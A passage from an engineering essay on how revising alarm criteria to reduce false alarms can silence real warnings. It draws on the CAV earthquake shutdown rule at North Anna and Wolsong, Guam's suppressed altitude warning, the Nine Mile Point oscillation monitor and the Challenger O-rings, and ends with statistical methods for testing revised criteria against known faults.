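Besides adding a CAV test, the guide narrowed the old rule in two other ways. The words "whichever is greater" raise the threshold at every plant whose own curve lies below 0.2 g. Thomas told his colleagues that the shaking at such a plant could exceed the spectra of both the OBE and the safe shutdown earthquake without counting as an exceedance. The guide also excludes motion above 10 Hz from the spectrum check, however strong it is. However, the NRC broadened the rule by adding the velocity test, which EPRI had not proposed. Campbell and Bozorgnia found that this test detects some large,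 distant earthquakes that the acceleration test alone would miss.

EPRI's *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Response to an Earthquake* (2015) call for operators to walk through the plant after every earthquake that they feel and the instruments register, and for an orderly shutdown if they find significant damage to equipment that matters for safe operation. The plant must therefore shut down if the earthquake exceeds both checks or if the inspection finds such damage. The checks now produce fewer false alarms, and the inspection can catch damage that they miss.

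### The margin below the onset of damage

EPRI had no data from damaged nuclear plants, so it calibrated CAV on power stations and other industrial plants that had been through strong earthquakes. Most of these were ordinary commercial construction with little or no earthquake design. EPRI chose the limit as a conservative estimate of the level below which shaking does not damage well-designed, well-built buildings. Nuclear plant structures are much stronger, so a limit that protects ordinary buildings should give nuclear plants a further margin.

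Campbell and Bozorgnia measured part of this margin with a large collection of earthquake records. They assumed that damage begins at the grade of the Japanese intensity scale where reinforced-concrete buildings with low earthquake resistance start to crack. At that grade the median CAV is about 0.61 g-s, nearly four times the limit of 0.16 g-s. Individual records vary widely, but in the fitted distribution only about 1 in 1,000 falls below the limit. One grade higher, the figure is about 1 in 76,000. On this evidence, the CAV check adds very few missed detections.

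Campbell and Bozorgnia inferred damage from an intensity scale and did not inspect the buildings at each recording site. They also applied the spectrum check when they selected their records, so their estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only the CAV check and leaves out damaging earthquakes that the spectrum check would already have missed. The estimate concerns cracks in concrete, not whether electrical equipment would still work.

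A second argument for the margin is weaker. Lee and Lee calculated the CAV of the artificial earthquakes used to design standard Korean plants and got 0.3 to 0.5 g-s. They concluded that 0.16 g-s is conservative because the plants can withstand those higher values. But an artificial record only has to match the design spectrum, so engineers can construct many records with different durations and therefore different CAVs. Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson (2015), in *Mineral, Virginia USA MW 5.8 Earthquake of 2011*, made the same comparison for their own plant and said it had limited value for this reason.

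Lee and Lee also built a tower of acrylic cylinders on a shaking table and adjusted its height until it always fell under shaking with a CAV of 0.16 and always stayed standing at 90 per cent of that strength. An operator could use such a tower as a simple indicator if the electronic instruments failed. The tower's fall does not show that 0.16 is the right limit, because they tuned the tower to that value.

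### North Anna, 2011

On 23 August 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 struck Virginia, about 11 miles from the two reactors of the North Anna plant. Both shut down automatically within seconds. Bhargava and colleagues, who worked for the operator, Dominion, traced the shutdowns to movement of the core and the detectors around it, which the protection system registered as a sudden change in the nuclear reaction. No earthquake alarm triggered them. *The North Anna Earthquake* (NRC, 2012) records that the plant also lost its outside power supply and that staff declared an Alert, the second-lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes. Since the reactors were already off, the revised rule determined whether they had to stay off until Dominion had shown that they were undamaged.

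The shaking exceeded the plant's design by a wide margin on some measures. The peak north–south acceleration was 0.264 g, compared with 0.06 g for the OBE and 0.12 g for the design basis earthquake. The response spectrum exceeded the OBE spectrum in all three directions. Between 2 and 10 Hz, it also exceeded the design basis spectrum by an average of about 12 per cent north–south and 21 per cent vertically, but did not exceed it east–west. The strong shaking lasted only about one second north–south and three seconds east–west.

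The CAV was 0.125 g-s east–west, 0.110 g-s vertically and 0.172 g-s north–south. The north–south value exceeded the limit by less than 10 per cent, but the check only requires one direction to exceed it. The earthquake therefore exceeded both checks.

The measurement had a weakness because North Anna had no free-field instruments. Dominion used a recorder on the foundation of the reactor building and argued that this was a fair substitute because the building stands on rock. An outside reviewer suspected that the east–west and vertical records were swapped, but Dominion checked the channels and disagreed. A swap would not have changed the result, because both of those values were below the limit and the north–south value was above it.

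Dominion's engineers, two teams of outside experts and NRC inspectors then inspected the plant. Staff ran more than 600 tests of instruments, pumps, valves and whole systems, and examined welds, buried pipes and nuclear fuel. They found no damage to any safety system. Some casks of spent fuel had shifted on their pad, two storage modules had cosmetic cracks, and a few other parts outside the safety systems had minor damage, such as chipped concrete under a tank. The NRC allowed a restart after 80 days. At the $300,000 a day per reactor that *Item B-50* assumed, the two idle reactors would have lost $48 million, and the actual loss in 2011 was probably higher.

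This was a false alarm for the hazard the rule is meant to detect. It was the kind a conservative limit should produce, because the CAV was just above 0.16 and far below the level at which ordinary buildings begin to crack. EPRI's 2015 guidelines, to which two of the North Anna engineers contributed, kept the limit at 0.16.

### Wolsong, 2016

Korea used the older type of rule. *Criteria for Exceedance of Operating Basis Earthquake* (Choun and Kwon, 2018) explains that a Korean plant must shut down if either the peak ground acceleration or the response spectrum exceeds the OBE, regardless of CAV. In 2016, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Gyeongju, about 28 kilometres from the Wolsong plant. The peak acceleration at the site was 0.12 g, above the OBE of 0.1 g, so the operator manually shut down all four units. Inspectors found no damage.

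Choun and Kwon estimate that shaking of that strength has a CAV below 0.16 g-s, because Korean earthquakes contain so much high-frequency motion. Under the American rule, Wolsong could have kept running while staff inspected it.

| Earthquake | What the shaking exceeded | Highest CAV (g-s) | Result under the American rule | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean substation, 1999 | OBE spectrum near 10 Hz | 0.04 | Keep running | None found |
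| North Anna, 2011 | OBE and design basis spectra | 0.172 | Shut down | None to safety systems |
| Wolsong, 2016 | OBE peak acceleration | Below 0.16 | Keep running | None found |

Choun and Kwon also examined 60 records from five Korean earthquakes. When they scaled the records to a peak of 0.1 g, the Korean limit, the average CAV was 0.13 g-s. They report that only eight of the records exceed the OBE under the American guide. This shows how many alarms the American rule would remove, but it gives little evidence about detection, because a rule that never fired would remove all the alarms and they did not match the records with damage at the sites.

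None of the three earthquakes in the table damaged safety equipment, so they can help show whether the revised rule gives false alarms, but not whether it would detect a damaged plant. EPRI's guidelines list three more earthquakes that exceeded a plant's design, all in Japan between 2005 and 2007, and none of those damaged safety equipment either. The known cases of damage still come from the ordinary buildings and industrial plants that EPRI used to derive the rule.

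### Relays and other sensitive equipment

The main objection to the revised rule is that some equipment in a nuclear plant does not fail the way buildings do. A relay is a switch that one electrical circuit uses to control another. Fast shaking can make its contacts bounce, which engineers call chatter, and a circuit may respond as if somebody had operated the switch, even when the shaking leaves every wall intact. EPRI derived the CAV limit from physical damage, and the spectrum check ignores everything above 10 Hz, so both parts of the rule are least able to detect the motion that disturbs relays most.

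The North Anna plant lost its outside power because relays on several transformers reacted to the earthquake and switched the transformers off. That earthquake exceeded the rule's limits, but a shorter one might have operated the same relays without exceeding them.

Supporters of the rule can reply that a shutdown order comes too late to protect against chatter. Chatter ends when the shaking stops, and by then its effects have usually appeared in the control room as tripped equipment or false signals. The operator has about four hours to process the earthquake records and about eight to complete the first inspection. The shutdown rule therefore only has to deal with lasting effects, such as a breaker left in the wrong position.

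Under EPRI's guidelines, operators inspect the plant for relays that have operated without cause, especially in circuits that lock in a new state and could stop equipment from working later. They also open a sample of electrical cabinets, look for loose connections and check the station batteries. The guidelines acknowledge that the rule's two checks do not cover shaking that exceeds the design only above 10 Hz, and that such shaking can affect sensitive components. They treat it as a special case with its own actions.

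This reply is convincing for faults that staff can see, but less so for standby equipment, because a pump or relay can look sound and still fail in an emergency. The first inspection is visual and may omit high-radiation areas and the reactor containment unless staff suspect damage there. North Anna ran its large programme of functional tests because of the exceedance. If the north–south CAV had been only 0.012 g-s lower, the earthquake would have passed the CAV check, and the rule would not have required those tests unless the inspection had found damage. A modest set of tests on relays and standby equipment after any strong high-frequency earthquake would reduce this gap without a shutdown.

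### Why outsiders could check the revision

The new indicator is calculated from an earthquake recording, so anyone with the recording of an old earthquake can work out what the revised rule would have required and compare the result with the damage at the site. EPRI used this method to correct its formula in 1991 without waiting for new earthquakes. Outside engineers in the United States and Korea later repeated the exercise with records that EPRI had not used. The NRC also put its draft guide out for public comment (Meyer, 1996, *Office Concurrence on Final Rule*).

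The inspections matter even more, because staff look for damage after every earthquake they feel, even when the checks call for no shutdown. If they find damage after an earthquake that stayed within the limits, they have found a missed detection, which an alarm log alone would not show.

EPRI's guidelines make such a discovery more likely. Before any earthquake, staff should choose the equipment they will inspect afterwards and photograph existing cracks, so that they can recognise new ones. The guidelines define significant damage in advance, for example as a new crack in concrete more than 0.06 inch wide. The sample should include weak items with no safety role, such as ceramic insulators, because they break first. At North Anna, the inspectors found that the large unanchored water tanks and unreinforced masonry walls they checked were all intact, which is better evidence of mild shaking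 than an undamaged reactor building would be.

The revised rule defaults to a shutdown if a plant has no free-field recording, because EPRI's guidelines tell staff to assume that the CAV exceeded the limit unless they can justify another conclusion. Operators must therefore maintain their seismic instruments to benefit from the rule. Power Magazine's *Seismic Instrumentation at Nuclear Power Plants* puts the price of a minimum system at $120,000 to $180,000, less than the cost of one day of lost output.

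These safeguards do not apply when engineers use the limit for other purposes. Abrahamson and colleagues used the same 0.16 g-s limit to filter out small, harmless earthquakes from the calculations that determine how strong an earthquake a new plant must withstand. In their example, the magnitude of the earthquake that dominated the result rose from 5.25 to 5.8, while the overall hazard estimate fell. The filter may well be sound, since it replaces a crude cut-off by magnitude. But while an inspection may reveal a wrong limit within hours of a shutdown decision, an error in a design calculation is built into the plant and might go unnoticed until a strong earthquake.

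## How a revision can silence a real warning

Plant inspections after an earthquake can reveal damage that the revised shutdown rule missed, but many revised criteria have no such check. A real warning can then be missed because the criterion no longer applies where the hazard occurs, because it requires a steadier signal than a real hazard gives, or because people accept slightly worse readings each time.

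### Guam: an exclusion around the airport

Air traffic controllers in the United States have a computer aid called the minimum safe altitude warning, which compares each aircraft's transmitted altitude with a terrain map. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the computer alerts the controller, who can warn the pilots. The hazard is flying into the ground, and the indicator is the aircraft's present or predicted altitude.

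The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, installed the warning on the Pacific island of Guam in 1990. It covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. The warning often sounded for flights in no danger, probably because aircraft landing at Guam fly low over hills. In March 1993 FAA technicians prepared software that suppressed all alerts within 54 miles. The warning still worked only in a one-mile-wide ring out at sea, which was 3.6 per cent of the original area. The dates come from the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) and *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997).

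| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Technicians prepare the software with the one-mile ring |
| February 1995 | The software enters service |
| July 1995 | FAA evaluators note that the warning is suppressed but require no correction |
| April 1996 | A new software version enters service with the same ring |
| April 1997 | A second FAA evaluation does not mention the suppression |
| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes inside the suppressed area |
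| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the full warning |

Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center reportedly agreed to use the ring only until they found a better way to stop the nuisance alerts, but they left no record of the agreement. When the NTSB asked why they had chosen this change, the FAA could not give the specific reasons. Without a document that named an owner or an end date, nobody had to reconsider the ring when the software entered service two years later, or when technicians prepared the next version.

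The 1995 evaluators noticed the suppression, but the FAA had no established policy on how to operate the warning, so they listed it as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. Their report also mentioned a notice telling pilots about the suppression, but investigators could not find one. A new digital terrain map was on order at the time and already late.

Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul with 254 people on board, approached Guam at night in rain. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, had been out of service for reconstruction since 7 July. So the pilots had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed one point and above 1,440 feet until they passed another. The FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468* describes how they descended through both altitudes too early. At 1:42:26 a.m. the aircraft hit Nimitz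 Hill, about three miles from the airport, killing 228 people. The altitude warning mattered more than usual that month because the glideslope was off, but nobody had reviewed the exclusion when the reconstruction began.

The NTSB found that the original warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before the crash, at roughly 1:41:22. The approach controller was then on the telephone to another control centre, and the call ended eight seconds later. He had already passed the flight to the airport tower and could no longer speak to the pilots, so he would have had to call the tower, and the tower would have had to call the aircraft. The NTSB judged that 64 seconds was enough for all of this and for the crew to climb away. A second, cruder warning system at Guam, which the FAA had not suppressed, displayed a silent alert on a screen six seconds before impact.

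The NTSB still named the crew's failures as the probable cause. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two officers had not effectively monitored him. His fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by deliberately suppressing the warning and managing the warning system poorly.

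That weighting seems right. The aircraft's own equipment had been calling out its height above the ground, and when it warned that the descent was too fast, the first officer answered that the rate was fine. A crew that dismissed those calls might also have been slow to act on one from the tower. But the captain began to pull up about four seconds before impact, and a warning that led him to do so half a minute earlier would probably have saved the flight.

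A less drastic revision was also possible. Within 17 days of the crash, the FAA had adjusted the warning's settings and restored its full coverage, with about 18 nuisance alarms a day. Nobody recorded how many there were in 1993, so it is unclear how much the new settings reduced them. Controllers may still find 18 a day tiresome, but the warning now works where aircraft come close to the ground.

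Other sites besides Guam had gaps. The FAA rechecked the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it and found that nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar at Fayetteville, North Carolina. It also flew aircraft at 23 sites to test the warning directly, and the flights at Florence, South Carolina, revealed an unknown area where the warning was suppressed. Until then, inspections of new radars did not have to include the altitude warning.

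### Nine Mile Point: a count that kept restarting

Engineers can also reject false alarms by requiring a signal to persist. A smoke detector that waits ten seconds before sounding will ignore a puff of steam, and a real fire will usually still be burning after that time. But if the persistence test is too strict, the real hazard will fail it too and the alarm won't sound.

In a boiling-water reactor, the amount of steam in the core affects the nuclear reaction, and the reaction affects how much steam forms. Under some conditions, this feedback makes the power rise and fall about once every two seconds. Large enough swings can make parts of the fuel briefly lose the water film that cools them. Nine Mile Point Unit 2, in New York state, has an oscillation monitor to shut down the reactor before that happens. Constellation Energy Group's *Oscillation Power Range Monitor Inoperable Due to Non-Conservative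 Settings For Adjustable Parameters* (2003), the owner's report to the NRC, describes four channels of 30 cells, with each cell tracking the power in one part of the core. The reactor shuts down automatically when cells in at least two channels detect both a large enough swing and a long enough run of successive swings with matching periods.

GE Nuclear Energy's *Part 21 Report* (2002) explains how the monitor counts matching oscillation periods. When a cell detects an oscillation, it stores the period as a base and compares each later period with it. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the count goes up by one; otherwise it restarts. Random noise has no steady period, so it rarely produces a long count, especially when the tolerance is narrow.

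But a narrow tolerance also makes the count more likely to restart during a real oscillation. Suppose the base period is 2.000 seconds and the next three measurements are 2.025, 1.975 and 2.075 seconds. The count reaches three with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, but with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds it restarts after reaching two, because the last period differs from the base by 75 milliseconds.

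Nine Mile Point set the tolerance at 50 milliseconds, the lowest approved value. GE Nuclear Energy says this value was for monitors that sample the signal every 25 milliseconds, so the tolerance was only two samples wide. A smooth two-second swing is almost flat near its peak, falling by less than 3 per cent of its amplitude in 75 milliseconds. If the monitor times the swing from peak to peak, a ripple only a few per cent as large as the swing can therefore shift the apparent peak by three samples and restart the count. A filter was supposed to remove such ripples first, but its 3.0 Hz cutoff let too much high-frequency noise through.

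GE Nuclear Energy, the company behind the detection method, had noticed in August 2002 that the count could restart during a real oscillation. Its interim notice, in the NRC's *Part 21 Report* (2002), warned that this could delay a shutdown and was more likely with a tolerance near 50 milliseconds. (Part 21 is the federal rule under which suppliers report defects.) The company then simulated what would happen if both pumps that drive water through the core stopped, using tolerances of 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds. Counts restarted, more often with the narrower tolerances, and in the worst case a single cell could lose 10 to 12 seconds.

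In November 2002 the company nevertheless concluded that the problem was not a reportable defect. Each channel has 18 to 33 cells, depending on the plant, and any one of them can trip it. The company reasoned that because the cells restarted at different times, some would still finish counting in time. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the cells not all sharing a weakness, and every cell at Nine Mile Point used the same tolerance and filter. The company was concerned enough to recommend that plant owners reconsider the minimum tolerance, because the original design assumed that a real oscillation would produce an unbroken count.

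Eight months later, on 24 July 2003, a power supply in the plant's feedwater controls failed, according to the NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station* (2003), and a real, slowly growing oscillation spread across the core. The monitor shut the reactor down, and the fuel stayed well within its safety limit. Judged by the alarm log alone, the criterion would have seemed to work.

The designers had expected each cell to complete its count before the swings reached the amplitude limit, so that the reactor would trip as soon as they reached it. In the recorded signals, the swings in many cells reached the limit first, because the count had restarted repeatedly. The 2002 study had considered an oscillation whose period really changes as the reactor slows down. In July 2003 noise made the measured period jump about, so the simulations had not settled whether the count would finish in time.

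On 2 October 2003 GE told Nine Mile Point that it could no longer confirm that the plant's monitor would protect the safety limit in every expected oscillation. The plant declared all four channels inoperable and switched to other methods of detecting oscillations, which its licence allowed for 120 days. Two days later GE reported a defect to the NRC, whose *Event Notification Report for October 6, 2003* (2003) lists 24 reactors at 15 sites. The defect was in the range of approved settings, so a plant could follow the instructions exactly and still have a monitor that might trip too late. According to the owner, Nine Mile Point's monitor had not met its requirements since it went into service in April 2000.

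GE had tuned the monitor against recordings from reactors that had become unstable. Known positives like these are the best kind of test material, but the tests did not specify how soon the trip had to occur. A criterion that eventually fires on every known hazard can pass such a test and still fire too late to prevent the damage.

The danger was small because, even if the power had exceeded the safety limit, water would have rewetted the fuel every two seconds. The owner expected almost no rise in temperature, and GE saw no threat of fuel failure. There is no sign that anyone at Nine Mile Point had chosen the narrow tolerance to prevent false trips, but the case matters for revisions because engineers who have too many false trips can easily make the same choice. The monitor's makers were lucky to get a real oscillation that it caught with a wide margin. Another occurred at the Perry plant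 in Ohio in December 2004, and NRC's *GE Evaluation of OPRM Performance During Instability Events at Nine Mile Point* (2006) lists the company's studies of both.

### Challenger: a limit that moved with each flight

A limit can shift without anyone setting out to revise it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. The designers had not intended hot gas to damage the rings, so any erosion was a sign that the joint was not working as planned. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so engineers could measure the damage.

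The Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident traces erosion of the booster O-rings back to the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when a ring about 0.28 inches thick lost 0.053 inches. After more erosion in February 1984, engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the rocket's pressure. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, treated these figures as a safety margin and accepted erosion up to the calculated limit in a joint that was not supposed to erode at all.

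The accepted range kept widening. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53 °F (12 °C), inspectors found that soot had passed the first ring in two joints. Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable. On a flight that April, a ring in another type of joint, at the rocket's nozzle, never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring behind it eroded too. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

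An engineer who plotted only the depth of erosion in the type of joint that failed would have seen no upward trend, because no later flight before the accident exceeded the 0.053 inches recorded in 1981. But the list of problems that NASA had seen and flown with grew from erosion of one ring to include, by 1985, gas leaking past that ring and damage to the backup ring.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable, and flew again. A safe flight then became part of the evidence for accepting the next anomaly. She argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, and that the written analyses made each decision look careful. She rejects the popular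 explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule.

Vaughan also explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. Erosion would appear on one flight but not the next. When cold weather seemed to make it worse in January 1985, the engineers thought such cold was too rare to return soon. Later that year, damage became so common that it no longer seemed alarming, much as staff at Davis-Besse grew used to boric acid. Senior officials saw short summaries that left out most of the engineers' doubts.

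Officials noted that a ring had eroded only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that a safety factor describes a part that carries its load without damage. Erosion in a ring that should not erode means that the design has failed in some way, and it does not show how much safety is left.

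The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had given culture too much weight relative to power. The events of the evening before the launch strongly support his argument. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the joints below 53 °F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers, after a private discussion, overruled their own engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that a joint failure could cost lives, so he plainly did not consider the erosion normal.

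Vaughan answers that the same engineers had supported earlier flights with known erosion, and that their evidence that evening looked inconsistent because soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75 °F. Her account better explains why erosion stayed acceptable for four years, while Perrow's better explains why the engineers lost the argument on the last night. The difference matters because a limit fixed in advance can slow the drift but will not stop a manager who has the authority to waive it.

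Engineers often learn by accepting a little more each time. A first limit may be far too cautious, and experience is a good reason to relax it if that experience includes failures, or at least conditions close to failure. EPRI could calibrate its earthquake rule on shaking that had wrecked buildings. Every shuttle flight before Challenger had landed safely, so engineers could learn from those flights that a given amount of O-ring erosion had been survivable, but not how much more would be fatal.

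On the evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers compared only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear link with temperature. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63 °F or below had ring damage or leakage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. Challenger's joints were much colder than on any of these flights.

### Signs that a warning has gone

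Comparing alarms from before and after the change, sorted by place, time and type, can reveal a gap left by an exclusion. If alarms in one group drop to zero while the activity there continues as before, the criterion has probably stopped applying to that group. At Guam, the alerts near the airport stopped in February 1995 while aircraft kept landing. Some gaps cause no drop because they existed from the start, as with AI agents that a developer never connected to its monitoring. To find those, the owner has to list everything that can produce the hazard and check which items the criterion covers.

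Near-alarms are a sign that a persistence test is too strict. In these cases, the count rises and restarts several times during one disturbance, or the signal passes its amplitude limit before the count is complete. Engineers can see this only if the system stores the state of each condition as well as the final alarm. They should also study the alarms that did fire, as GE did in 2003, to determine how much earlier each should have come.

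Drift is easiest to see in people's written reasons for continuing to operate. One warning sign is a justification that rests mainly on the last anomaly having done no harm. Another is a waiver renewed for every flight or every month. Reviewers can compare the latest reading with what the designers originally expected, and ask the people in charge which reading would make them stop. If they name a more severe reading after each new anomaly, they are moving the limit to fit the readings.

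## Testing a revised criterion on known faults

Engineers can look for such signs only after a revised criterion has entered service. To learn beforehand whether it still detects the hazard, they need known positives, which are cases where they already know that the hazard, or a deliberate stand-in for it, is present. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Replay the records of past hazards through the old criterion and the new one.
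2. Seed faults, which means introducing defects on purpose, and see whether the new criterion fires.
3. Run both criteria side by side on working equipment, with the old one still in charge.
4. Inspect the cases that the old criterion flags and the new one does not.
5. Repeat the comparison on data that nobody used to design the revision.

### Replaying past hazards

A replay needs only stored readings and a reliable record of what was wrong at the time. Lewicki, Dempsey and colleagues compared three common indicators without running new gear tests, using vibration data from 24 sets of gears that had run in an earlier endurance study. One of them, NA4, was very good at detecting pitting, the small craters that fatigue leaves in the surface of gear teeth. The other two were average or worse.

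Because both criteria are applied to the same records, engineers should focus on the cases where they disagree, counting a hazard that only the old criterion detects as a loss and one that only the new criterion detects as a gain. They should also compare when each criterion triggers, because the monitor at Nine Mile Point tripped the reactor later than its designers had intended.

Archived records tend to be biased towards the old criterion. If staff investigated only when it fired, the records contain only hazards it detected, so it will score 100 per cent in the replay regardless of what it missed in service. A replay also cannot test detection of a kind of fault that has never occurred, or test an indicator that needs readings nobody stored. EPRI could recalculate its earthquake limit only because full recordings of old earthquakes existed.

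### Seeded faults in helicopter bearings

When the archive holds too few examples of a hazard, engineers can create some deliberately. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes a programme on one of the Army's helicopter models. Two "hanger" bearings support the long shaft that drives the tail rotor. If one fails, the tail rotor stops and the pilot loses directional control. The Army replaced these bearings after 2,750 flight hours regardless of their condition. It wanted to leave healthy ones in place for longer and rely on a vibration monitor, which more than 98 per cent of the aircraft already carried. The monitor calculates several indicators and rates each as Green, Yellow or Red. Red means that mechanics must remove the bearing at once.

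Engineers put faults into ten bearings and added an eleventh, with no seeded fault, from a service aircraft. They ran each bearing on a test stand for 300 to 1,500 hours, and specialists then took the bearings apart to establish their true condition.

| Seeded fault | Bearings | What the monitor showed | Condition after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut grease seal | 3 | No alerts | Green |
| Too little grease | 2 | Yellow alerts on both, and three Red alerts on one | Green |
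| Salt water and too little grease | 1 | Slight Yellow alerts | Green |
| Fine sand | 1 | 63 Yellow alerts in 2,298 readings | Green |
| Pit machined into the outer ring | 1 | No alerts | Green |
| None | 1 | No alerts | Green |
| Salt water | 2 | Hundreds of Red alerts on each | Red |

Eight of the ten seeded bearings were still healthy and fit to fly, so the monitor correctly raised no alarm for them. Counting all ten as faults, with only two clear alarms, would misleadingly put the detection rate at 20 per cent. Putting sand in a bearing may not create the hazard. The Army saw how unpredictable such attempts are when it ran two bearings from the main rotor's controls with only a thin film of grease. One lasted more than 700 hours with no change in any indicator. The other overheated after about 200 hours, in a failure that took only about five hours to develop.

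Engineers need to establish the true condition of each test piece independently of the monitor. Even a teardown can be wrong, as when one report did not mention any damage to a ring that had a machined pit 0.031 inches across.

The Army then combined these results with readings from other bearings, for a total of 22, three of which were Red. The monitor's Red threshold for an indicator called dual-band energy was 35 g, and the three Red bearings had readings of 40.4, 47.5 and 49.5 g. Analysts fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve engineers often use for failure data, to those three values. They looked for a threshold that at least 90 per cent of Red bearings would exceed, with 90 per cent confidence, and got 31.91 g. The fitted curve alone would have given about 38 g, so most of the further reduction to 31.91 g allows for the small number of bearings.

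This revision made the alarm stricter, in exchange for relaxing the replacement rule. The old and new thresholds flag the same four of the 22 bearings, all three Red ones and a healthy one that read 48.8 g. No threshold for dual-band energy could have separated the two groups, because that healthy bearing scored higher than two of the Red ones. A second indicator, bearing energy, separated them completely, with every Red bearing above 10 and every healthy one below 5. The analysts could not fit a Weibull curve to it, so they based the new threshold on dual-band energy. With only three Red bearings, the clean separation may be luck, but it was a good reason to test bearing energy further.

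### How many known positives are enough

The three Red bearings prove very little by themselves. If a criterion misses a share m of all hazards, the chance that it catches n independent hazards in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were higher than that, the chance of n detections in a row would have been less than 1 in 20.

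| Known positives, all detected | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When the number of cases, n, is more than 30, 3/n is a good approximation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it does not happen.

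The Army uses the same formula with 90 per cent confidence and a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, which requires 22 known positives. If the monitor misclassifies one of them, the requirement rises to 38. At 95 per cent confidence and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, a single miss raises the number from 59 to 93. The Army calculated its 31.91 g threshold from only three bearings, 19 fewer than the formula requires, and relied on the Weibull curve to make up for the missing data. The curve may be right, but three bearings are too few to confirm its shape.

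Requiring a revised criterion to detect every known positive can reject good criteria. Revision B in the earlier example of 10,000 checks detects 95 per cent of hazards, but it would detect all 59 known positives in a test only about one time in twenty. It is better to decide in advance how many misses to allow. With 30 known positives and up to four misses allowed, revision B would pass 98 per cent of the time, while revision A, which detects 70 per cent of hazards, would pass 3 per cent of the time.

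The formula also requires independent cases. The two corroded hanger bearings produced 3,553 sets of readings between them, but they count as two known positives, because anything unusual about a bearing affects all its readings.

A good result on one type of fault does not carry over to another, so the Army asks for 22 known positives for each way a part can fail. *Planetary Gearbox Fault Detection Using Vibration Separation Techniques* tested detection methods on faults seeded in the gearbox of an OH-58C helicopter, in which several "planet" gears turn around a central "sun" gear. The methods detected cracks and surface damage in the planet gears but could not clearly detect cracks in the teeth of the sun gear. Averaging the results over all the faults would have hidden this gap.

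### Running both criteria and auditing the difference

Seeded faults show little about false alarms in normal use, so the next step is to run the two criteria side by side. Staff keep responding to the old criterion while a computer records what the new one would have done. This exposes practical faults that a replay can miss, such as a wrongly connected sensor. It also lists every case where the two criteria disagree.

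A trial that raises no alarms is weak evidence that the revised criterion can detect the hazard. If the hazard is present in one check in a thousand, a trial of 1,000 checks has a 37 per cent chance of never encountering it. Staff also cannot find hazards that both the old and revised criteria miss unless they inspect some of the cases that neither flags.

The most informative cases are those that only the old criterion flags. In the example of 10,000 checks, revision A suppresses about 902 alarms, of which two or three are real. If staff inspected all 902, they would probably find the real ones and learn that the revision misses about a quarter of the hazards that the old criterion caught. If they inspected a random 300, they would have a 30 to 45 per cent chance of finding no real ones.

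In larger systems, inspecting every suppressed alarm is impractical. Suppose a revision suppresses 9,000 alarms in a year, and inspectors examine a random sample of 300 and find no real hazards. The formula gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, so the 9,000 could include about 90 real hazards. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many hazards the revised criterion still catches. If it catches 200 a year, missing 90 would mean that it misses almost a third of the total.

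To bring the limit down from 90 to 9, inspectors would have to examine about 2,550 of the suppressed alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that none was a real hazard, they would have to examine 8,550, or nearly all of them. Examining a reasonable number of alarms and finding no real hazards can therefore rule out a large loss of detection, but not a small one.

These figures assume that inspectors choose the sample at random and recognise every hazard they see. If they recognise only 80 per cent of hazards, the limit rises from 90 to about 112. Inspectors should also examine the suppressed alarms that seem most suspicious, in addition to the random sample. Finding a hazard among them is a reason to stop the revision, but if inspectors find none, they can't apply the formula to these hand-picked cases.

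Adding the 95 per cent upper limits from several sites gives a combined limit that is too high. Suppose that three sites each suppress 9,000 alarms and each finds no hazards in a sample of 300 of them. The limit for each site is about 90 hazards, so the three limits add up to 270. But if each site really had 90, the chance of three clean samples would be only about 1 in 8,000. The 95 per cent limit for the three sites together is still about 90. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine several results.

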